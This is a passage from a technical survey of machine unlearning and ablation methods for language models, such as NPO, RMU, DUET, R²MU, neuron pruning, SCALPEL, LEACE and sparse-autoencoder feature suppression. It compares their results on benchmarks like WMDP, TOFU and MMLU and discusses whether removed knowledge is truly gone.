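Gradient difference has also made the model assign a high probability to B, because B had been the second most likely answer. Something similar happens in real models. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that applying gradient ascent to a distilled reasoning model moved probability to alternative answers and hardly at all to refusals, so the model fluently made up facts.

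Maximum entropy has a different weakness. If the method fully succeeds, the model produces random tokens whenever the forbidden subject comes up. A network that had never learned multiplication would still predict a number after an equals sign, but a uniform output makes a comma as likely as a digit. The method did well in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, with 80% accuracy on the retained problems and 1.3% on the forgotten ones, compared with 62% and 6.8% for RMU. However, that experiment used a small network trained for the purpose, and the wanted and unwanted skills were both simple to specify.

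### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the idea of pushing the forbidden text down but adds a brake. It comes from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO has only the worse ones, namely the forget set. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning, the forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

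As the forbidden text becomes less likely, the ratio approaches zero and so does the loss, which can't go any lower. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.18 by the time the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. A smaller $\beta$ makes the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

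On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that could make the model forget 10% of the authors convincingly while largely preserving its usefulness. The resulting model typically answered questions about those authors with a well-formed sentence containing the wrong facts. A model that had never heard of them would behave in roughly the same way, so this is a success by the privacy standard, but a developer who wants a model to admit ignorance would see it as a failure.

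TOFU may also make unlearning look easier than it is for most specialist models. Its facts enter the model through a short fine-tuning run, whereas hazardous knowledge usually comes from the general model's original training. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) later reported that NPO lowered the WMDP biology accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a general model, only from 63.7% to 62.7%.

### RMU, representation rerouting and ELM

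RMU acts on the network's internal state and leaves the output to follow from it. Write $M_\theta(x)$ for the activations at a chosen layer, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The two terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\left\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{r}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\left\|M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2\right].$$

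Here $u$ is a random direction, not the uniform distribution it denoted under maximum entropy, and $c$ is a constant that sets how far to push. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes, the direction is drawn once before training and stays fixed, so the target is the same for every forget text. If training reached this target exactly, the later layers would receive the same signal for every question about viruses and could not distinguish between the questions. The second term keeps the activations on retain texts where they were.

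RMU needs only raw text on the forbidden subject and changes only a small part of the network. Che and colleagues updated layers 5 to 7 of 32. The choice of layer matters because activations in middle and late layers can have a larger norm than the target $c\,u$, and training then fails to move them to it.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues used a less arbitrary direction, in a method they called CUT. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", CUT took the activations produced by the prompt "You are a novice at penetration testing" and subtracted those produced by the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". It then pushed the activations on hazardous text along this difference, from expert towards novice. They replaced CUT with RMU in the published version.

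Representation rerouting also works on internal states. It trains the model so that its state on forbidden text is orthogonal to the original one, meaning that the cosine between the two is zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(M_\theta(x),\,M_{\theta_0}(x)\right)\right)\right].$$

This lets the model settle into any of many new states, whereas RMU prescribes one. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) returns to the idea of the novice and trains the model to behave like someone who doesn't know the subject.

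Che and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. The table shows the best version of each method, before anyone tried to recover the knowledge.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 52% | 0.13 |
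| RMU | 26% | 59% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 61% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 0.76 |

All four methods reduce accuracy on the hazardous questions to chance, but they differ in what else they damage. The methods that train the model towards a specific new state or behaviour cause much less of this damage than the one that only trains it away from the old text. Fine-tuning brought back much of the hazardous knowledge in all of these models, so these results do not show that the knowledge is gone.

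### Why related knowledge suffers first

An unlearning step on one text changes how the model handles others because they share weights. In the last layer the effect has an exact form. The scores there are $z = Wh$, where $h$ is the internal state and $W$ a weight matrix. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the scores on a forget example with state $h_{\text{f}}$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,g\,h_{\text{f}}^{\top}$. On any other text with state $h$, the scores then change by

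$$\Delta z = -\eta\,g\,(h_{\text{f}}\cdot h).$$

The step has nearly its full effect on any text whose state is similar to $h_{\text{f}}$, even if nobody wanted the model to forget that text, and no effect on a text whose state is orthogonal to $h_{\text{f}}$. The effect is less simple in earlier layers, but the most exposed texts are still those that the network represents similarly to the text being forgotten.

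Results from CUT on Zephyr-7B are consistent with this. Li and colleagues used CUT to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge. In separate trials, they unlearned groups of MMLU subjects and tested related ones. The figures show accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning.

| Removed | Its own score | Neighbour | Neighbour's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 65.5 → 29.3 | Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 |
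| Biosecurity | 65.5 → 29.3 | College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 |

Unlearning removed ordinary virology along with the weapons-related kind, but it barely affected college biology, which is less closely related. In the larger Yi-34B, accuracy on computer security fell from 84% to 46%. Nobody had tried to remove the knowledge tested by the WMDP chemistry questions, and Zephyr's score on them fell only from 44.2% to 40.5%, so a developer can't count on one round of unlearning to deal with hazards it didn't target.

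The retain term is supposed to prevent this damage, and without it the methods can ruin a model's general performance. When Zhong and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with no retain data, WMDP biology accuracy fell to 25.8%, but MMLU fell to 25.5% as well. With retain data, MMLU stayed at 57.2% and biology accuracy rose to 31.9%. The retain term weakened unlearning far more with gradient ascent. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on retain data kept MMLU at 57.3% but cancelled almost all of the unlearning, leaving biology accuracy at 62.8%, less than a point below where it began.

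The retain and forget terms don't always conflict. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the retain term's weight initially improved NPO's forgetting too, perhaps because the retain term preserved the form of an answer while the forget term changed the facts. Beyond a certain weight, forgetting got worse again.

A retain set preserves only knowledge similar to what it contains. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, which contains little virology. They had also collected harmless biology papers and computing texts for the retain set, but CUT worked better without them because training on closely related material partly retaught what CUT was meant to remove. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the disturbance itself, which affects all features of the internal state alike, including those shared by wanted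 and unwanted knowledge.

The developer of a headline sorter avoids most of this problem because the retain set can be made of financial headlines, which are far from the forbidden subject. For a model that reviews code for security holes, the review task is closely related to the forbidden subject, so it is the ability that unlearning is most likely to damage.

### Distilling a prompted teacher

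DUET, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that a model can often feign ignorance on request. Put an instruction in front of each question telling the model that it has unlearned the Harry Potter books, and it will decline to answer questions about them while answering others normally. The weakness is that anyone who can remove or override the instruction gets the knowledge back. DUET therefore uses the instructed model as a teacher and trains the same model, without the instruction, to match it:

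$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{k\in C_K}\ell\left(g_\theta^{k}(x),\ g_{\theta_0}^{k}(x_{\text{ic}}\oplus x)\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a question, $x_{\text{ic}}\oplus x$ is the same question with the instruction in front, and $g^k$ is the score of token $k$ before conversion to probabilities. $C_K$ contains the $K$ tokens that the teacher scores highest, and $\ell$ is a distance that limits the influence of extreme values. The same formula applies to forget and retain questions. On a retain question, the instruction hardly changes the teacher's scores, so the student's scores barely change when it is trained to match them.

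Zhong and colleagues set $K$ at 1,000. A single token gave too little guidance and reduced general ability somewhat, while 5,000 included irrelevant tokens and weakened the forgetting. The wording of the instruction mattered more than $K$. When the teacher was told to refuse every question, the student forgot less about Harry Potter and lost much of its ability to answer other questions.

DUET trains on questions without answers, so developers don't have to collect hazardous text. To unlearn Harry Potter, it used 100 questions totaling 1,319 tokens, compared with about 1.44 million tokens in the books. After training, the overlap between Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 500 test questions and the correct answers fell from 40% to 6%, and the model's MMLU score did not change. On Zephyr-7B, DUET cut WMDP biology accuracy from 63.7% to 29.4%, and MMLU rose slightly.

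Ordinary refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on written refusals, left the same biology score at 64.8%. The model had learned to refuse certain questions but could still pick the right option from four. DUET changed the scores of many tokens at once, and the effect carried over to a format it hadn't trained on. However, DUET trains the model to imitate one that still has the knowledge but responds as if it didn't. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unlearned model is only refusing on the surface. The paper also applies DUET only to general models, not to specialists.

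### Distilled models that reason in writing

Most direct evidence on unlearning in distilled models comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Studies usually test two models distilled from the large model DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama-8B and the other on Qwen-14B. Both are general-purpose models, but developers made them the way they make many task-specific models, by training an existing smaller model on a stronger model's output.

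Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to both and asked another model to judge the written reasoning on WMDP questions. A trace counted as a leak if it supplied relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. They then extended RMU into a method they call R²MU. It divides each forget text into segments, has the model reason about each of them, and pushes the activations on those traces $r_i$ to the random target as well:

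$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unthink}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|M_\theta(r_i)-c\,u\right\|^2\right].$$

Another term holds the activations steady on worked solutions to maths problems. Without it, the 8B model scored zero on all three reasoning tests, which cover maths and science. The table shows percentages, and its last column gives the average score on those tests.

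| Model | Correct WMDP answers | Traces that leak | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untreated | 61.8 | 72.5 | 52.7 |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7 | 19.7 | 49.5 |
| 8B, R²MU | 30.9 | 1.0 | 52.6 |
| 14B, untreated | 75.7 | 86.5 | 65.7 |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6 | 31.2 | 48.9 |
| 14B, R²MU | 30.7 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

After RMU, the final answers are close to chance, but nearly a third of the 14B model's reasoning traces still leak information RMU was meant to remove, which a check of the answers alone would miss. Forcing the model to begin with an empty chain of thought barely helped, nor did penalising words such as "wait" that mark reconsideration.

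Wang and colleagues' scoring overstates how well R²MU works, because it counts irrelevant content, including gibberish, as successful forgetting. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on a version of TOFU with written reasoning, using the 8B model after fine-tuning it on the invented authors. R²MU stopped every leak in the answers, but on 95% to 100% of the forget questions the model's reasoning collapsed into incoherent text, often an endless loop with no answer. Yan and colleagues found the same collapse in the 8B model and a milder one in the 14B. Their analysis suggests that the disturbance spreads from the forbidden content to the point where the model should finish reasoning and begin its answer.

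The standard losses instead removed too little. Maccoby and Wang found that when the model had to forget 5% of the authors in the benchmark, 78% of answers still leaked after gradient difference, and 68% after training on "I don't know" responses that included reasoning. Yan and colleagues report better forgetting for both methods on the same model and benchmark. The two papers scored leaks differently, and Maccoby and Wang consider the benchmark's original measures biased, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

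Yan and colleagues argue that the older losses fail because they never specify how the model should continue once it reaches forbidden content. Their method, GUARD, specifies this by having another model rewrite the student's own traces that leak this content, so that they shift to uncertainty and end in a refusal. Training then finds a short sequence of artificial input tokens that makes the unchanged model follow the rewritten traces. Finally, as in DUET, the guided model serves as the teacher, and the student learns to behave the same way without the extra tokens.

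With 5% of the authors forgotten, GUARD left a more usable model than R²MU, but one that leaked more of the forgotten information. GUARD scored 0.84 for forgetting in answers and 0.62 in reasoning, where 1 is complete, while R²MU scored 0.96 and 0.93. GUARD's replacement text scored 0.85 for quality, against 0.02 for R²MU's, and the model's average on hard reasoning tests fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. Training the guided teacher on answers alone left the score for forgetting in reasoning at 0.14, so training must also include example reasoning traces.

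REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's method, reached almost complete forgetting with no collapse, but it does not change the weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning, and when it finds a leak, the system cuts the text there and inserts a learned signal that steers the model to a refusal. That may suit a company that hosts its own model, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without the classifier.

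### Before or after specialisation

A developer can apply unlearning before or after specialising the general model. Lee and colleagues recommend unlearning first when the developer already plans to distil the model, because a student that starts from random weights can learn only from the treated teacher's outputs. Their evidence comes from small networks they made themselves. The recommendation also doesn't extend to students that start from an existing model's weights, as the DeepSeek ones do, because unlearning in the teacher doesn't remove any virology knowledge already in those weights.

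Developers who make specialists by fine-tuning or pruning have reasons to unlearn last. Any later training, even on harmless data, could undo the unlearning. By the end, the developer also has the job's own data to use as a retain set and knows every form in which the specialist produces text. The reasoning models are an example of why that knowledge helps, because distillation had given them a new place for forbidden knowledge to appear, and RMU's ordinary forget set didn't cover it. The drawback of unlearning last is that every specialist needs its own round, whereas a single treated general model could have served for all of them. None of these papers tests both orders on the same model, so the case for either order is inferred from experiments designed to answer other questions.

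## Ablation of neurons, weights and directions

In ablation, a developer finds the parts of a network that an unwanted skill depends on and disables them. Unlearning by further training instead adjusts many weights at once, and the optimiser determines where the changes are made. Ablation often needs no training, and it works to the extent that the skill depends on parts that other skills don't use. Researchers have tried it on whole neurons, single weights, and directions in the internal state that don't correspond to any single neuron.

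### Deleting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a method they call selective pruning. They used it to remove coding, a powerful skill that is safe to experiment with. Their forget set was code from GitHub, and their retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. For each neuron $n$ they measured the average size of its activation $z_n$ on each dataset $D$,

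$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,$$

and ranked the neurons by the ratio

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ratio favours specialists. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on prose scores 6. One that averages 2.0 on code and 1.5 on prose scores only 1.3, so it stays for longer, although it is more active on code than the first.

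They worked mainly on the feed-forward layers, which process each position in a text separately. At each step they deleted the top 2% of neurons by zeroing all the weights into and out of them, then measured the activations again. They repeated this 50 times, until no neurons were left. Measuring again helps because another part of a network sometimes takes over the function of a deleted one. However, the repeated cuts did only slightly better than a single large one.

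In OPT-6.7B, a general model from Meta, ablation could cut next-token accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing it by about 5% on general text. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by about 20%. Perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text harder to predict, had increased 64-fold on code by the time it doubled on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from prose, which suggests that it may also be hard to remove a code reviewer's ability to write exploits without harming its ability to review code.

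The results also depended on the model. In the smaller OPT-1.3B, the gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text reached 59.6 points when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons, but only 28.4 when they pruned attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, it was about 46 points for both types of neuron. They suspect the cause is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. OPT had dropout in its feed-forward layers and Pythia had none. This surprised them, because they had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by spreading them out. If they are right, how cleanly a developer can remove a skill from a specialist model depends partly on how another company trained the general model.

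Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesise that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour completely instead of hiding it. They didn't test this by retraining the pruned models because they thought it would take too many resources. They also leave open whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out as code.

### Single weights and low-rank edits

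Deleting a neuron deletes every weight attached to it, including weights that serve other skills. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compared this with deleting individual weights. They tried to remove Python from Pythia-14m, a general model with only 14 million parameters, and judged methods by the model's loss on Python after a fixed amount of relearning. One method deleted the neurons that were most active on Python and least active on ordinary text. Another scored each weight by multiplying the activations at its two ends, and deleted weights based on that score.

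Ablating weights worked "dramatically better" than ablating whole neurons, which the researchers take as proof that neurons are too coarse a unit. But ordinary unlearning by backpropagation was better than either at locating what to change. The researchers report the comparison among their negative results, without figures, and ran it on one very small model. It is a useful warning about neuron pruning, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be in a commercial task-specific model.

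Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, give up the assumption that a skill has its own components. They treat it as a few directions spread across all the weight matrices. To find them, they freeze the model and train a LoRA correction of rank 2 on its attention and feed-forward matrices, so that each matrix can change along only two directions. For a question $x$ with a right answer $y^+$ and a wrong answer $y^-$, the loss is

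$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x).$$

After training, the model should find "adios" as likely as "bonjour" when asked for the French for "hello". Three penalties limit the damage. Two keep the correction small and sparse, and the third limits its effect on general text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\frac{\alpha}{r}B_lA_lh_l(x)\right\|^2\right],$$

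where $h_l(x)$ is the internal state at layer $l$ and $L$ the number of layers.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate correction for each of 24 skills in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small general chat model. The table shows eight of them. Perplexity on general text was 11.12 before any edit.

| Skill to remove | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 11.11 |
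| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 13.56 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 11.21 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 12.42 |
| Translation | 82.5% | 57.5% | 11.05 |
| World knowledge | 76.3% | 65.8% | 12.36 |
| Language generation | 100.0% | 77.8% | 50.60 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 11.04 |

Accuracy on the target skill fell in 23 of the 24 cases, and the average across all 24 fell from 67.5% to 41.6%. A score that covers all 24 skills fell only from 0.497 to 0.472. Target accuracy rose only for spatial reasoning, by one correct answer in a test of 40, so that edit probably had no effect. The smallest falls are just as uncertain. World knowledge, the category closest to the facts that WMDP tests, lost only about 10 points.

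The scores of 0% are weaker evidence of removal than they appear. In the paper's main experiments, an answer counts as correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the wrong alternative, so a model without the skill should score about 50%. If the same rule produced the 0% for mathematics, the edited model never gave the right answer the higher probability. The loss allows this because it keeps falling after the two answers become equally likely. In one published example, the right answer's probability went from 0.31 above the wrong answer's to 0.22 below it. Like Deeb and Roger's model that always gives the wrong founding year, a model edited this way still holds the information.

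SCALPEL, which finds its edit by training, did compare well with methods that first locate important components and then damage them. Fu and colleagues tried eight such methods, adding noise to the ten components each one ranked highest, and limited SCALPEL to ten components too. One task was to work out who receives the book in a sentence such as "Alice gave a book to". Adding noise to the components found by causal tracing, an established method, lowered accuracy on this task by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity from 11.1 to 104 and reduced the score for overall capability from 0.50 to 0.04. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and left perplexity at 11.2 and overall capability at 0.49.

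However, the size of the drop depends heavily on the set-up. In that comparison, moral reasoning fell by 28 points and analogical reasoning by 20. In the 24-skill experiment, which used a different version of the model, moral reasoning fell by 75 points and analogical reasoning by 4.5. As with any LoRA correction, subtracting this one restores the whole skill. A developer could merge the correction into the weights before release, but Fu and colleagues ran no relearning test, so it is unknown how long the merged edit would last.

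### Erasing a direction

Some methods leave the weights alone and act on the internal state $h$ as it passes through the network. Suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction $v$ of length 1, so that $h\cdot v$ is large when the concept is present. Subtracting that part of the state,

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v,$$

leaves nothing along $v$. The difficulty is that other directions may be correlated with the concept too. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, deals with all of them at once. It takes a set of internal states with a label $z$ for each, such as whether the text is about viruses, and finds the smallest change to the states that makes

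$$\text{Cov}(h',z) = 0.$$

When this holds, no linear classifier can predict the label from the state any better than by ignoring the state altogether. The solution has an exact formula:

$$h' = h - W^{+}P\,W(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state. $W$ rescales the states so that their dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally, $P$ picks out the directions that still vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

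The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. For example, suppose the state has two coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the concept is whether they match, so that $z = h_1h_2$. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about $z$, so the covariance between the state and $z$ is already zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, but a network with one nonlinear layer can compute $z$ exactly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may be able to recover such a concept too. LEACE also needs labels, and labelling texts by topic is much easier than labelling everything a model needs to reason about the topic.

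### Suppressing features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given labels. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's internal states. It rewrites each state as a combination of features, taken from a dictionary of thousands, and the training keeps most of them at or near zero at any one time:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f,$$

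where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The training loss is $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$, which rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features. If one feature responds only to the unwanted subject, turning it down should remove that subject and little else.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, measured how close real features come to this. They fine-tuned four small general models on TOFU's invented authors and chose one author at a time to forget. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on the other authors from its average on the chosen one. They took between 50 and 500 features with the largest differences and multiplied feature $i$ by

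$$w_i = e^{-4\tilde c_i},$$

where $\tilde c_i$ is its difference rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the selected group. The most specific feature falls to about 2% of its strength, and the last one selected is unchanged. Their measure of selectivity is the rise in loss on the chosen author divided by the rise on the others.

| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-1B |
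|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 features | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 features | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 features | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the larger models but not the smallest. In GPT-2 Large, the chosen author shared 90% of the most relevant active features with the other authors when the dictionary was smallest, and 47% when it was largest. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap instead rose to almost 100%. No layer was consistently the best place to intervene. Even at the best average selectivity, 6.06, the damage for authors the model was supposed to remember was about a sixth of that for the chosen author. Because selectivity is a ratio, a high value doesn't show that the model has forgotten very much.

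In an early attempt to remove hazardous knowledge, Farrell and colleagues (2024) looked for features that fired often on the hazardous biology texts and rarely on harmless ones, and clamped them to a negative value whenever they became active. This worked less well than RMU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that a conditional version of this clamping preserves safe knowledge better than either method.

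All of this works only while the autoencoder is running inside the model, and Hatua and colleagues say that nothing is permanently removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) demonstrates this most clearly, using a related method that redirects internal states without editing any weights. Applied to Zephyr-7B, the method reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The model's weights are unchanged and still contain everything they did before, even though these two scores alone would suggest that the removal had succeeded.

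Anyone who has the weights can leave out the extra step, as with REDaCT's classifier. Other work, including *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), instead uses the features to guide lasting changes to the weights.

### Limiting the rank of the weights

The reversible control that Rauba and colleagues propose for least-privilege models works on a whole weight matrix at a time. It replaces a matrix $W$ with a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order and uses only the first $g$ of them:

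$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i^{\top}.$$

The setting $g$, which the operator can change between requests, limits the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions it can act along. An ordinary decomposition of a trained matrix degrades quickly when its rank is reduced. Rauba and colleagues therefore trained the factors further, optimising the model at each step both at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank.

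In one experiment, models were trained on three small tasks with strings of symbols, and their rank was then lowered to about 6% of its maximum. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy fell from 99% to 92% at checking whether brackets match, from 100% to 78% at finding one string inside another, and from 99% to 71% at comparing lengths. Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 96% accuracy on all three. Accuracy fell more on hard problems than on easy ones. Rank is therefore a poor measure of capability, since a model with a sixteenth of its rank may still do nearly everything the operator hoped to withhold.

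A uniform cut can't single out a subject, so Rauba and colleagues also lowered the rank of selected feed-forward matrices. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, most cuts to a single matrix had no significant effect on five groups of MMLU science and maths subjects, but a few affected particular subjects. An automatic search then combined up to nine cuts, starting from those that lowered scores on the unwanted subjects by at least 1 point and on the others by no more than 1 point on average. They report that this suppressed chemistry alone, or chemistry and biology together, without degrading the other subjects. The selectivity is good, but they measured it on a very small model and against a handful of neighbouring sciences.

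They also asked whether a low rank merely hides the answer. They told Pythia-1B, trained on the bracket task, to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At high rank the model failed the task, but a linear classifier could still read the right answer from its internal state. At rank 64 and below, the classifier was close to chance as well. They conclude that low rank removes the computation itself. This is reasonable for the network as it runs at that setting, at least for answers a linear classifier could find. However, the unused pieces are still stored beside the network. An operator could delete them to make the reduction permanent, but the researchers did not test how quickly the smaller network would relearn. They accept that fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

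### Do skills sit in particular parts?

Selective pruning assumes that they do, and there is some good evidence for it from real specialists. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen2.5 models that their developer had specialised for maths or code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They scored each feed-forward neuron by

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{job}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_n+\epsilon},$$

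the difference between its average activation on the job and on other material, divided by how much it varies. The other material was reading comprehension and everyday conversation.

Deleting the highest-scoring neurons brought the models close to failure at about 5% and to complete collapse near 10%, while their answers on other material stayed fairly close to the original model's. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons did far less harm to performance on the specialist task but changed the answers on other material most. This is what one would expect if a small group of neurons were essential to each specialism.

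They then tried to repair the models that had lost their lowest-scoring neurons, with two training passes over about 7,000 examples of the job. The table shows the most heavily pruned versions, with maths scores from GSM8K and code scores from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Specialist | Original | 35% of neurons deleted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
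| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Code, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning on 7,000 examples restored between 43% and 59% of what each model had lost. That is very little data compared with the models' original training, so most of the recovered skill was probably still in the remaining weights. The study didn't fine-tune the models that collapsed after losing their most specialised neurons, which is the case that matters for removing a skill, so we don't know how much of their ability would have come back.

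Some of the measured damage was not a loss of skill. With 35% of its neurons removed, the 7B maths model fell into repetition in 99.6% of its outputs, yet it still answered 57.9% of the problems correctly. In most cases it had worked out the answer but then failed to stop generating text. The collapsed models also produced incoherent text on their target tasks. Their steadier performance on the other material is evidence against a general breakdown, but long chains of calculation or code may be more sensitive to damage than a short answer about a passage.

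Attention heads give an even sharper picture of localisation. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, switched off random groups of heads in general Llama and Qwen models and recorded the accuracy $y$ each time. They then solved for the effect $x_j$ of each head, assuming that the effects roughly add up and that most are zero:

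$$\hat x = \arg\min_x\ \frac{1}{2M}\left\|y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\right\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|x_j|.$$

$\Phi$ records which heads were off in each of the $M$ trials, and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. This method found the important heads with up to 50 times fewer trials than testing them one by one. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on a skill such as maths by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

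But when Bair and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the important heads and switching off most of the others, the models performed poorly. The important heads were necessary for the skill but far from sufficient. The researchers also found universal heads, whose loss damages many skills at once. A test on only one skill would make such a head look specific to that skill.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for attention heads whose removal improves performance on a task. They tested every head in three general models of about 3 billion parameters, kept the ten whose removal helped most on each task, and tried removing every combination of up to three of those. They chose the combination on one set of problems and measured its effect on another. In SmolLM3, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. Accuracy rose in all 12 pairings of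 model and task, but by less than 3 percentage points in most of them.

They offer a possible explanation in a toy network trained on two tasks that disagree about one input, $U$. Task A requires the network to ignore it, and task B requires it to multiply $U$ by $a$. Given equal weight on the two tasks, the best single multiplier $w$ minimises

$$\tfrac12\left[w^2+(a-w)^2\right],$$

which gives $w=a/2$ and an error of $a^2/4$ on each. They proved that training can concentrate this compromise in one head. If someone removes that head, $w$ becomes zero, so the error on task A disappears while the error on task B rises to $a^2$. They don't claim that this is what happens in SmolLM3. Still, it shows how a well-trained general model can contain parts that hold back one of its skills. A developer who cuts heads to remove one ability, or just to save memory, might therefore strengthen another.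 Measuring only the ability that the cut was meant to remove would miss this.

### Why a large drop doesn't show where knowledge is stored

Suppose that one part of a network looks up a fact $m(x)$ and another supplies a signal $s$ that lets it through to the output:

$$\text{output} = s\cdot m(x).$$

Setting $s$ to zero makes every answer wrong. An ablation study would rank $s$ as the most important component for every fact the network stores, although $s$ itself stores none of them and restoring it would bring them all back. Real networks are far more complicated, but the single bias that held back Hinton and colleagues' digit classifier on threes was a similar case. The same problem affects Bair and colleagues' five maths heads, which might do the arithmetic or might carry numbers to the layers that do it. Accuracy would collapse in either case.

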